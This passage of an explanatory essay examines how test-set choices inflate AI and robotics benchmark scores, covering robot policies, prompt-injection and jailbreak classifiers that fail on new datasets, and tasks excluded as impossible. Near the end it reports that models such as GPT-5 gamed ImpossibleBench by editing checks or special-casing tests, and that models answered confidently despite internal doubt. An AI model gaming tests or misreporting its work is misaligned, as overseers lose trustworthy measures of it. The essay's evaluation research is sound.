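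Li and colleagues then checked how close the test materials were to the training data. They compressed each model's representation of its inputs into a two-dimensional map and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. By this measure, the training data covered 93% of the test materials when training excluded all elements from the fifth row of the periodic table, 76% of the magnesium compounds, and only 13% of the oxygen compounds. R² was still above 0.9 for the covered oxygen compounds but close to zero for the rest.

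Whether a left-out element is close to the training data can depend on how a model represents elements. ALIGNN and the tree-based models use properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so their description of magnesium resembles those of similar elements even if no training compound contains magnesium. A language model in the study took chemical symbols as text. It did well on a random split but came last in most of the tests that left out an element, possibly because its input didn't show which elements are alike.

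The distinction also affects conclusions about scale. Deep-learning researchers had described accurate prediction of materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues found that the training data covered 92% of those materials. Error on them fell steadily as the training set grew, and was lower than on an ordinary random test. For materials far from the training data, more data helped little or made predictions worse. With hydrogen left out of training, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. With fluorine left out, an increase from 100 to 100,000 materials also made an already poor result worse.

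A developer who tested only on the five-element materials would have good evidence that more data improves predictions for that kind of material. Extending the conclusion to new chemistry in general would be a mistake, since more data makes predictions for hydrogen worse. Li and colleagues also note that density on the map is related to error only on average, so some materials in dense regions still have large errors.

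### Robots that repeat their training

Robotics has a more extreme example. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually test these policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They typically run each task 50 times, and the best policies succeed almost every time. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 runs, or 98.35%.

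*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, scenes, objects and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A policy can therefore succeed by roughly repeating the movements in its training data.

Some policies seem to do this. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle normally stands. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still picked up the salad dressing.

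LIBERO-PRO varies the appearance of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the background. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% when the objects moved or the task changed, although one policy, π0.5, still succeeded in 38% of runs in one group of tasks after the objects moved. Changes to wording and appearance lowered scores less, but Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to policies ignoring the instruction and the object, which is not robustness.

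Later policies do better, though not by much. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used policies, scored 0% throughout. π0.5 averaged 11%, and the best version of their own policy averaged 27%.

### How LIBERO-Plus selects and grades its tasks

A second extension of LIBERO changes more things, mostly by smaller amounts. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. They generated 14,000 candidate tasks, ran existing policies on them, and discarded the tasks that all or most of the policies solved. They then balanced the rest across types of change, which left 10,030 tasks.

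They also ran four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) on every task and graded each task by how many of them solved it. Tasks that all four solved are level 1, tasks that three solved are level 2, and so on up to level 5 for tasks that none solved.

This filtering selects tasks after seeing the results, which lowers scores. Success on the 10,030 remaining tasks underestimates success on the original 14,000, at least for the policies used for the filtering. But filtering can explain less than a third of OpenVLA-OFT's drop from 97.1% on LIBERO to 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Even if the model had solved all 3,970 discarded tasks, it would have scored only about 78% on the full set.

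The levels measure how difficult the tasks were for four particular policies, not how far the tasks are from the training data. Other tasks may be hard for a later policy. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80.4% success at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5, so its policy failed about a fifth of the tasks that all four policies had solved and passed more than half of those that all four had failed. Luck probably contributes too, since researchers normally run each LIBERO-Plus task only once.

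Fei and colleagues also show that new training data can make a test much less distant from what a model has seen. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 new demonstrations, which they generated with the same software as the test tasks but with different settings. The camera angles, for example, differed from those in the test by 5°. Success under changed camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data did not vary the robot's starting pose, and success when that pose changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The policy's overall score of 79.5% is therefore mostly evidence of how well it handles the kinds of changes included in its training data.

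LIBERO-Plus results are therefore more informative when a policy's final training used only the original LIBERO demonstrations. Developers call these results zero-shot, although earlier training on other robot data may have included many camera angles and kinds of lighting. The highest zero-shot score published by autumn 2026 appears to be 89.6%, in the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026). *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1%, *Track4Action* (2026) 82.3%, and *PLaW-VLA* (2026) 72.7%.

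Several policies have results on both tests. Feng, Sun and Li's *PAIR* (2026), which adds a component to the existing policy VLA-Adapter, reports both, as does *RoboSeed* (2026), which tests the policy ABot-M0.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 40.6 points |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3% | 59.1% | 38.2 points |
| VLA-Adapter with PAIR | 98.4% | 64.2% | 34.2 points |
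| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 points |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 16.7 points |

The last four policies score within two points of each other on LIBERO but are spread over 21 points on LIBERO-Plus, where the one with the lowest LIBERO score of the four ranks first. A buyer can therefore no longer use LIBERO scores to choose between them.

The LIBERO-Plus average also hides large differences between types of change. PLaW-VLA's policy succeeds in 93.6% of tasks with a changed background but only 41.5% with a changed camera viewpoint. StellaVLA's policy beats a comparable one by 23.5 points on camera changes but by only 0.1 on object layout. Published totals are not always comparable. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tests its own policies on a 15% sample (1,506 tasks) but takes other policies' scores from Fei and colleagues' paper.

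### Classifiers that recognise the dataset

Companies that deploy language models often use a classifier to catch malicious prompts. These include jailbreaks, which are written to bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or documents that an AI agent will read. Researchers usually report a classifier's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

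Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, the classifier had an AUC of 0.997. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training on all the datasets except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every dataset. The pooled AUC was 0.912, so the chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a benign one rose almost thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 8.8%.

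AUCs for three other language models also fell, from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, the Llama classifier's accuracy on it dropped by only 1.2 points in one case, but from 94.5% to 69.1% in another.

A likely explanation is that the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier that recognises an email as part of the Enron archive can label it "benign" on that basis alone. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But single-label datasets do not fully explain the gap, because the average gap was even larger, at 12.5 points, in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, excluding one heavily malicious outlier.

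Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause. Removing 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Seven attempts to close the gap, most of them standard techniques for handling data from different sources, also failed.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and five kinds of classifier. Average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the classifier. Accuracy also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 between left-out datasets, compared with a reported 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test. The paper elsewhere gives the cross-validation figure as a spread in AUC of 0.01 percentage points, so the two numbers may not be strictly comparable.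 On one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five classifiers flagged more than 97% of the conversations as malicious.

A company that saw only the cross-validation result would expect nearly the same accuracy everywhere. With the larger spread, the average is a poor guide to how the classifier will do on the next source of prompts. Some of the spread comes from using one fixed cutoff for every dataset. A company could adjust the cutoff if it had labelled prompts from its own users, but those prompts would then no longer be a new source.

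### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The problem also affects out-of-distribution detectors, which use a classifier's activations to score how much each input differs from the training data. Developers often tune a detector on some images from an unfamiliar dataset, then test it on other images from the same dataset. This test catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has only learned to recognise the dataset.

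In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026), Lee and Kang measured the difference by fitting each detector in two ways and testing both versions on the same images. One version was fitted on other images from the test dataset, and the other only on different unfamiliar datasets. Their baseline was a detector that needs no fitting.

Under the usual procedure, a linear detector on ImageNet beat the baseline by 9.78 AUC points (on a scale of 0 to 100). When Lee and Kang left out the whole dataset, the gain fell to 2.52 points, so about three quarters of the original gain had come from recognising the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the usual procedure showed a gain of 13.67 points, but the detector was 6.14 points worse than the baseline on a dataset it had not seen, so a developer who trusted the usual test would have replaced the baseline with a worse detector.

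Lee and Kang found that the inflation depended more on a detector's inputs than on its number of adjustable parameters. They gave one detector an image's distance from each known class, in a fixed order, so that it could learn that a certain dataset looks a bit like, say, spiders. Another received the same kind of distances sorted by size, which hides the class names. With 13 parameters each, the inflation was 11.45 points for the unsorted distances and 2.27 for the sorted ones. Raising the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, with the same inputs, added only 1.61 points on ImageNet, so ordinary overfitting from too many parameters explains little of the inflation.

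For linear detectors, they derived a formula for the inflation. Picture the familiar images as a cloud of points, and let Δ be the arrow from the centre of this cloud to the centre of the test dataset. Let θ be the angle between that arrow and the average arrow to the other unfamiliar datasets. Then

inflation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

where the inflation is a difference in how many standard deviations separate familiar from unfamiliar images. If every unfamiliar dataset lies in the same direction, θ is zero and practice on one carries over fully to another. The more the directions differ, the more a detector can gain by learning the direction of the dataset on which developers will test it. Across 274 combinations of inputs and ImageNet models, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured inflation was 0.973.

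Tuning on unfamiliar data doesn't always inflate results. Many published detectors have a single constant that developers choose using one designated validation dataset, and Lee and Kang found essentially no inflation from this. Where fitting detectors did inflate results, the inflation shrank as they added datasets, and was still shrinking when they ran out.

### When a near test is the right one

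These distant tests are unfair when the claim is only about inputs that resemble the training data. A company that sells a robot for a fixed workstation has no reason to care how it performs when the camera moves. LIBERO is a reasonable test for a robot that will repeat 40 known tasks with objects in nearly fixed positions. A random split is right for a classifier whose prompts will keep coming from the same sources in the same proportions. If developers collect new training data at every site before deploying there, they should test on new cases from known sites, because the system will never have to work at an unknown one.

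It is also reasonable to broaden the training data so that it resembles more of the conditions a model may face. Mintun and colleagues found that models generalize between similar-looking transforms, and that a broad mixture of augmentations can prepare a model for many corruptions. The robot policy trained with new camera angles also became better at handling new camera angles, but its score shouldn't be offered as evidence about changes nobody has thought of yet.

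Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing may give scores that are too low or too high if the datasets are unlike the prompts that real users send. If the datasets were built in the same way, the left-out one is still fairly close to the others, and the test understates the drop in accuracy that users will see. Developers could report accuracy on data both close to and far from the training data, and estimate how often each kind occurs in use. On one of Fomin's datasets, accuracy was 95.8% with training data from the same source and 77.8% without. If a tenth of a company's prompts came from new sources like this one and the rest came from familiar sources, overall accuracy would be 94.0%. If half did, it would be 86.8%.

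That calculation assumes that the share of distant cases stays fixed. In security it often won't, because an attacker who discovers that a classifier misses prompts in an unusual format will send more of them. A slow change in users or equipment can also increase the share. A safety claim covers rare cases too, so a test on data close to the training data isn't enough to support it.

### Measuring and reporting distance

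Developers can measure the distance between test and training data in several ways, and the best choice depends on what might change. For a robot, physical units are often enough. Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by increasing amounts and recorded the success rate at each step. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. A buyer can compare a curve like this, but not a single score, with how precisely workers will place objects.

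To compare test images, text or molecules with the training data, researchers usually need a learned representation. They can then measure the distance to the nearest training example, as Mintun and colleagues did for augmentations, or the density of nearby training examples, as Li and colleagues did for materials. When the data comes from several sources, Fomin suggests training a classifier to identify the source. If it succeeds easily, a model tested on the same sources may be scoring well by recognizing the source.

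All of these measures can miss differences that matter. A representation that ignores floor moisture will place a wet floor next to a dry one. A representation from a separate model is safer because it does not share all the blind spots of the system under test. It is also safer to check that error rises with distance. Difficulty is not a substitute for distance, since a blurred photograph of a familiar object can be hard and an unfamiliar object can be easy.

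Once developers have a measure, they can sort the test cases into bands by distance and report the score and number of cases in each. They can then measure the same distance for a sample of real inputs and weight the bands accordingly:

estimated score = Σ (share of real inputs in band b) × (score in band b)

Suppose the hospital robot trained only on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, and succeeds in 98% of deliveries on such floors, 80% on floors between 0.3 and 0.5, and 20% on floors below 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) If 90%, 7% and 3% of the hospital's deliveries fall into these bands, the estimated overall success rate is 94.4%. The estimate still depends on the tested deliveries in each band being typical of that band.

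Sometimes the sample of real inputs will contain cases farther from the training data than anything in the test. Weighting can't fix this, because there is no score for the farthest band. Developers can collect test cases in that band or split the data so that the test is deliberately distant (a later section covers this). Until they have tested the band, they should report it as untested and state the share of real inputs that falls in it, rather than use the score from the neighboring band.

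## Leaving out cases judged impossible

Developers sometimes leave a case out of a test because they think no system could pass it. For example, if sheet ice covers a hospital's entrance ramp, the engineers of a delivery robot may decide that they would learn nothing about the robot from a trial there. They may be right, but dropping the ramp raises the reported score, even though the robot is most likely to slide into someone there.

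Researchers who train robots in simulators must decide how to treat impossible cases before training begins, so their field defines these cases most precisely.

### Adversaries that set impossible tasks

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes over many attempts so as to earn more. Its return is the total reward from one attempt. Whereas domain randomization picks training environments at random from set ranges, robust training, also called minimax training, uses a second program, the adversary, to pick environments in which the policy earns as little as possible. Let θ stand for the settings of one level (one fully specified simulated environment), and U(π, θ) for the average return of policy π on it. Minimax training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

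min over θ of U(π, θ)

A policy that scores well by this measure does well on every level the adversary could have picked, as a safety claim requires. But an adversary rewarded only for the policy's failures will pick levels where failure is certain.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes two simulations in which an adversary can make the task impossible. A policy that fails whatever it does cannot learn which actions are better. In one simulation, the adversary designs mazes by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point, and it can wall off the goal. In the other, it pushes on the joints of a one-legged robot called a hopper. The researchers raised the limit on its force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary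 held the hopper's reward at zero for the rest of training.

Domain randomization has no opponent, but developers still have to decide how far its ranges extend. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) varied the engine strength of a simulated moon lander between 8 and 20. According to a footnote, the task is unsolvable below 7.5 if nothing else changes. They tested over the same range, so the test left out strengths from 7.5 to 8, which should be harder than anything in it but apparently not impossible. That omission hardly matters here. The ordinary practice they describe, in which developers adjust the ranges by trial and error after a policy fails, is more worrying. If developers also test within those ranges, each adjustment can remove cases from the test that the policy could not handle.

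### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the adversary for regret, which is how much more a policy could have earned on a level than it did. Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so they train a second policy, the antagonist, on the same levels as the main policy, the protagonist:

regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

In PAIRED, an adversary builds levels for two policies, a protagonist and an antagonist. Regret is how much better the antagonist scores than the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist get more reward when regret is high, and the protagonist gets more when it is low. In a maze with no route to the goal, both policies score zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. It gets rewarded only for levels that the antagonist handles better than the protagonist, and these have to be solvable.

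One of their theorems shows why regret is a better target. Suppose every return is clearly a success or a failure, meaning the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. That policy's regret on any level is at most the spread within one group, which is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret there at least as large as the gap. So the policy with the smallest worst-case regret must succeed wherever success is possible. Minimax training doesn't guarantee this, because one unsolvable level makes every policy's worst case a failure, however well it does elsewhere.

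In tests on mazes that no policy had trained on, PAIRED solved 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth, minimax training solved 10%, and domain randomization solved none. In a harder maze, PAIRED solved 18% and the other two methods solved none. The tests used ten trials for each of five training runs.

Policies usually earn more for finishing quickly, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains most from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Such levels are useful for learning, but a developer who wants to know how badly a policy can do needs the hardest solvable level.

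### A threshold for feasibility

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) provide a definition for this purpose in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. They call a level θ λ-feasible if the best policy for that level earns at least λ on average. The feasible set is

F(λ) = {θ : max over π of U(π, θ) ≥ λ}

The best policy can differ between levels, so a level may be feasible even if no single policy can handle it along with all the others. During training, the adversary may still pick an infeasible level, but it then receives a penalty C, which is large enough that picking such a level is never worthwhile.

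They illustrate this with a robot looking for a bowl. The adversary hides the bowl in a left cabinet, a middle cabinet that is harder to reach, or a right cabinet that is locked. The robot can't see the bowl and must decide whether to try to fetch it. Suppose it earns 3 for fetching the bowl from the left cabinet, 2 from the middle one, −5 for a failed attempt and 0 for not trying. (These payoffs are invented, but have the same pattern as theirs.) The adversary can always use the locked cabinet, where any attempt fails, so the robot gets its best worst-case payoff by never trying.

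With λ = 1 and C = 500, the values Lanier and colleagues use, the robot can earn at most 0 when the bowl is in the locked cabinet, so that hiding place is infeasible and the adversary loses 500 for choosing it. The adversary switches to the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to try every time. If nobody will ever lock the bowl away in practice, this is the better policy.

The second example, Lava World, is a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal, and the policy loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, the attempt ends with a penalty of 15, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, every goal in the lava is infeasible. The minimax adversary always puts the goal in the lava, and the policy learns to jump in at once, because losing 15 points is better than searching the platform for all 20 steps and losing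 20. Domain randomization produces the same behaviour, since most of the randomly placed goals are in the lava too. Only the feasibility rule produced a policy with the best possible worst case over goals on the platform, though regret training came closer than the other two methods.

Lanier and colleagues measured all the methods only by their worst-case return over F(λ). They could work out this set exactly in Lava World, but had to estimate it for their other tests, which used three simulated robots under random horizontal forces. For each robot they tried 121 settings of the forces, trained seven specialist policies on each setting (847 training runs in total), and kept the settings on which the specialists averaged at least λ. Their method did well at all three values of λ they tested, while minimax training consistently failed.

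This measure fits the claim, which is explicitly about feasible levels. But if the specialists fail to find the best policy, they underestimate what is possible, and some feasible settings are left out of the test. These will tend to be the hardest to learn.

### How a higher threshold raises the score

For any fixed policy, raising λ can only raise the reported worst case or leave it unchanged. The proof takes two lines:

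1. If λ′ > λ, any level whose best return is at least λ′ also has a best return of at least λ, so F(λ′) is contained in F(λ).
2. The lowest score in a smaller set cannot be below the lowest score in a larger set that contains it.

An average has no such guarantee, but it will usually rise too. The threshold removes only levels where even the best policy scores below λ, so the policy being tested must also have scored below λ on them.

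The hospital robot shows how much room this gives a developer. (The numbers are invented.)

| Floor | Best possible success rate | This robot's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry tile | 99% | 98% |
| Wet vinyl | 95% | 80% |
| Ramp with melting snow | 60% | 20% |
| Ramp with sheet ice | 5% | 0% |

The robot's worst-case success rate is 0% with no threshold, 20% with λ at 50%, 80% with λ at 90%, and 98% with λ at 97%. The engineers could describe each of these as the worst-case success rate on feasible floors. A reader who doesn't know λ cannot tell whether the robot copes with snow or has only encountered dry tile.

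### The difficulty levels of a walking benchmark

Developers can get a similar effect by making every level easier. The benchmark in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026) is a useful example because Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas explain what they did. They use five simulated four-legged robots to compare fourteen curricula, which are rules for choosing the levels a policy trains on. Eight numbers specify the terrain, including its slope, stair height and trench width. A robot succeeds if it never falls and ends far enough from where it started.

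A difficulty setting d shrinks each level toward flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

At d = 1 the terrain is at full difficulty, with uphill slopes of up to 18° and upward steps of up to 5 cm for a robot of reference size. At d = 0.25 the limits are 4.5° and 1.25 cm. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the full ranges using W01-TEK, a robot built at their university, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for it. The other four robots did much worse on full-difficulty levels, so the benchmark uses d = 0.25 for its headline results.

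The table gives the best success rate for each robot and the curriculum that achieved it.

| Robot | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Random levels, full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W01-TEK | 91.2% (ACCEL-grow) | 43.5% (Terrain-CL) | 59.0% (ACCEL-grow) |
| Go1 | 64.0% (ACCEL-LP) | 19.1% (Terrain-CL) | 45.8% (Terrain-CL) |
| Go2 | 34.1% (Terrain-CL) | 4.4% (ACCEL) | 33.4% (ACCEL) |
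| Barkour | 60.1% (Terrain-CL) | 5.0% (Terrain-CL) | 45.2% (SFL) |
| Spot | 17.9% (PAIRED+BiBC) | at most 5.0% | 23.2% (PAIRED+BiBC) |

Barkour's headline success rate of 60.1% comes from an easier setting and is 55 points higher than its rate over the benchmark's full range of terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues do not present it as the full-range rate. They give the best full-difficulty scores in the same paragraph that introduces the easier setting, and the full results in their appendix.

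The low scores are due partly to terrain and partly to the steering commands the robots receive. Some commands turn a robot so much that it ends up near its starting point even if it follows them perfectly. With perfect steering, Go1 would succeed on about 70% of levels and Spot on about 62%. Go1's score of 64.0% is therefore close to the maximum, and the benchmark still includes some levels that are impossible because of the commands rather than the terrain.

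The held-out terrain consists of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no curriculum trained on. On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the curriculum that did best on easy random levels did not do best on this terrain. ACCEL-LP, which favours levels where the policy is improving, came first on Go1's easy random levels but scored 40.4% on its held-out terrain, significantly worse than Terrain-CL, which moves robots to harder ground once at least half of them succeed. On Barkour, SFL, which favours levels that the policy solves about half the time, solved only 31.1% of the easy random levels, about half the leader's share. It still came first on held-out terrain, though its lead over Terrain-CL was small and not statistically significant.

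The benchmark results also support limiting difficulty during training. On Go1, plain domain randomization trained on random full-difficulty levels solved 3.9% of such levels, while a version trained only on almost flat ground (d = 0.1) solved 13.2% of them. The benefit was much smaller on W01-TEK, and there was none on Spot's headline levels. PAIRED's theoretical advantage did not help much on these robots. On Go1, it solved 28.9% of the headline levels, compared with 34.9% for plain domain randomization. The theorem applies to a policy that has minimized its worst-case regret, and real training may stop well short of that.

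### When "solvable" means that a tested policy solved it

In an appendix, Gilewicz and colleagues also report success on only the levels they count as "solvable". Nobody can prove which terrains a robot could cross, so they count a level as solvable if any policy they tested for that robot crossed it at least once. They tested fourteen curricula, with five training runs each and four attempts per run, which makes 280 attempts at each level.

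This definition is circular. Which levels count depends on the policies being tested, so a level that none of them can solve is left out. If a developer applied the rule to a single policy that always got the same result on a given level, the policy would score 100% however bad it was. Adding a stronger policy to the comparison could lower the other policies' scores, because the test would then include levels that only the stronger policy can solve.

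Leaving out levels judged impossible raises the best full-difficulty score from 4.4% to 8.6% on Go2 and from 5.0% to 8.8% on Barkour, but only from 19.1% to 21.4% on Go1. These figures imply that this exclusion removed about half of Go2's levels but only about a tenth of Go1's.

Some of the missing levels are probably impossible, but others may only have been too hard for these policies after this much training. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising when training stopped. On Go2, no curriculum produced a policy that reliably crossed even the narrowest trenches in the test, while the best curriculum on Go1, a similar robot, produced one that managed trenches of up to 2.7 cm. Go2's failure looks more like a problem with training or simulation than a physical limit of the robot.

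Gilewicz and colleagues sensibly use one set of attempts to decide which levels are solvable and another to score the policies, so the same lucky attempt cannot both qualify a level and count as a success on it. They warn that the set of solvable levels depends on the policies in the study, so scores are comparable only within one robot. Their rule is also lenient, because one success in 280 attempts keeps a level in. A stricter rule would have removed more levels and raised the scores further.

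Testers can avoid circular reasoning by proving a case impossible without relying on any policy's results. A simple search program can do this for a maze by showing that no route reaches the goal. No such program exists for walking robots, so a cautious tester would report the unsolved levels as unsolved rather than impossible.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI faced similar choices in 2019, when it trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its method, automatic domain randomization, started with a single simulated environment and widened the ranges of the simulation's parameters as the policy improved. This limited the difficulty during training without anyone having to decide what level was impossible.

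*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports two policies that performed about equally well in simulation, though one did poorly on the real hand. The task, which was easier than solving the cube, was to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained on manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a simulated test with the same ranges, but only 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy trained with automatic randomization averaged 46.7 in the same simulated test and 32.0 on the real hand.

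The researchers had to decide how thoroughly to scramble the cube itself. OpenAI reported a 20% success rate on the hardest scrambles, which take 26 face rotations to undo, and 60% on simpler ones that take 15. The hardest scramble took 43 successful moves, including flips of the whole cube, and the researchers set a halfway mark at 22. The two success rates correspond to two and six successes in ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate on the hardest scrambles could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

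Reporting only the simpler scrambles would have tripled the success rate, but the announcement gave both figures. In most of their experiments, though, the researchers made another part of the task easier by using a cube with built-in sensors. The angles of the faces were difficult to read from camera images, and the researchers didn't want errors in reading them to add to the hand's errors.

OpenAI also disturbed the hand while it worked, "to test the limits" of the method. The news site of Sophos, a security company, lists a rubber glove on the hand, nudges from another hand, and pokes from a stuffed giraffe. It reports that the hand could still perform most flips and face rotations under every disturbance tested, though not at its best. The researchers chose these disturbances themselves, so the result doesn't extend to others, such as a wet cube.

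Completing "most" moves is also a much weaker result than solving the cube. The hardest scrambles take 43 moves. If each move succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the hand would solve only 11% of these scrambles.

### The case for leaving impossible cases out

Excluding impossible cases makes policies easier to compare. If every policy scores zero on a share q of the levels, each policy's average score is (1 − q) times its average on the remaining levels. Including the impossible levels therefore preserves the ranking but shrinks the differences between policies. On Barkour, the fourteen curricula scored between 1.0% and 5.0% at full difficulty and between 20.9% and 60.1% at d = 0.25, where it is far easier to see which curriculum is better. Excluding impossible cases also lets testers use their limited trials on cases that distinguish the policies.

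Including impossible cases distorts a worst-case score even more. In the cabinet game, including the locked cabinet gives a robot that never tries a better worst-case score than one that always fetches the bowl when it can. Likewise, over all goals in Lava World, the policy that jumps straight into the lava has a worst case of about −15, while a policy that searches the platform for all 20 steps has a worst case of −20. A tester who included the goals in the lava would therefore prefer the policy that never looks for the goal.

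Developers can also choose λ on principled grounds, and Lanier and colleagues give two. If developers know a lower limit on what a good policy could achieve in every environment the system will actually meet, they can set λ at or below that limit without leaving out any of those environments. Or they may not care how the system behaves where even a good policy would fall below some threshold. For instance, a warehouse owner may not mind where a robot wanders when no path leads to its target shelf.

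The first justification holds only if λ is no higher than what the best possible policy could achieve in the worst real conditions, which may be well below what the customer wants. Suppose a hospital requires 90% of deliveries to succeed on every floor, and the engineers set λ at 90%. The snowy ramp, where even the best policy would succeed only 60% of the time, is then excluded from the test. The hospital would not learn from the test that no robot can meet its requirement there. To keep the ramp in the test, the engineers have to set λ at 60% or lower.

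### What systems do when they cannot succeed

The second justification is weak when safety matters, because impossible cases fail to separate policies only when the score counts nothing but completed tasks. A warehouse owner will also care where the robot wanders if people are walking in the aisles. On the icy ramp, one robot might stop at the top and call for help while another slides into the street. Both have a delivery rate of 0%, and a test that leaves out the ramp cannot show the difference between them.

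Some researchers therefore build tests entirely from impossible tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the automatic checks so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one check requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two checks require different answers to the same question. The models are instructed to follow the task description, not to modify the checks, and to stop and explain if a check is wrong. A model can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

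GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in large programs. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter puzzles. Some models edited the checks. Others wrote code that recognised a particular check and returned the expected result, or redefined when two values count as equal. An ordinary benchmark would usually count these tricks as successes, so a tendency to cheat can also inflate a capability score.

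On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. Some of the 92% may reflect confusion about what the user wanted, because the loosest prompt asked for code that follows the description and passes all the checks, and no code could do both. But the choice of prompt made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks, so a developer who tested only those would have had no reason to prefer the strictest prompt.

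Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did something similar for questions in *AbstentionBench*. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating its weight. A good response identifies what is missing or admits uncertainty. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background information from ordinary maths and science problems.

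One study tested 20 language models and measured how often each abstained when it should. Abstention ranged from nearly always on one dataset to almost never on a dataset of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves scores on answerable problems, reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. Some models' reasoning expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem has no solution, but their answers often don't.

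A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models studied are also more than a year old, and current ones may behave quite differently. The studies are still good evidence that success on solvable tasks is a poor guide to behaviour on unsolvable ones. On one of the AbstentionBench datasets, models that answered more questions correctly were worse at abstaining.

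A test also can't consist only of impossible tasks. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, and a robot that never moved would pass a test of whether it slides on ice. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also check whether models abstain when they should answer. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues also report each model's score on the original, solvable programming tasks.

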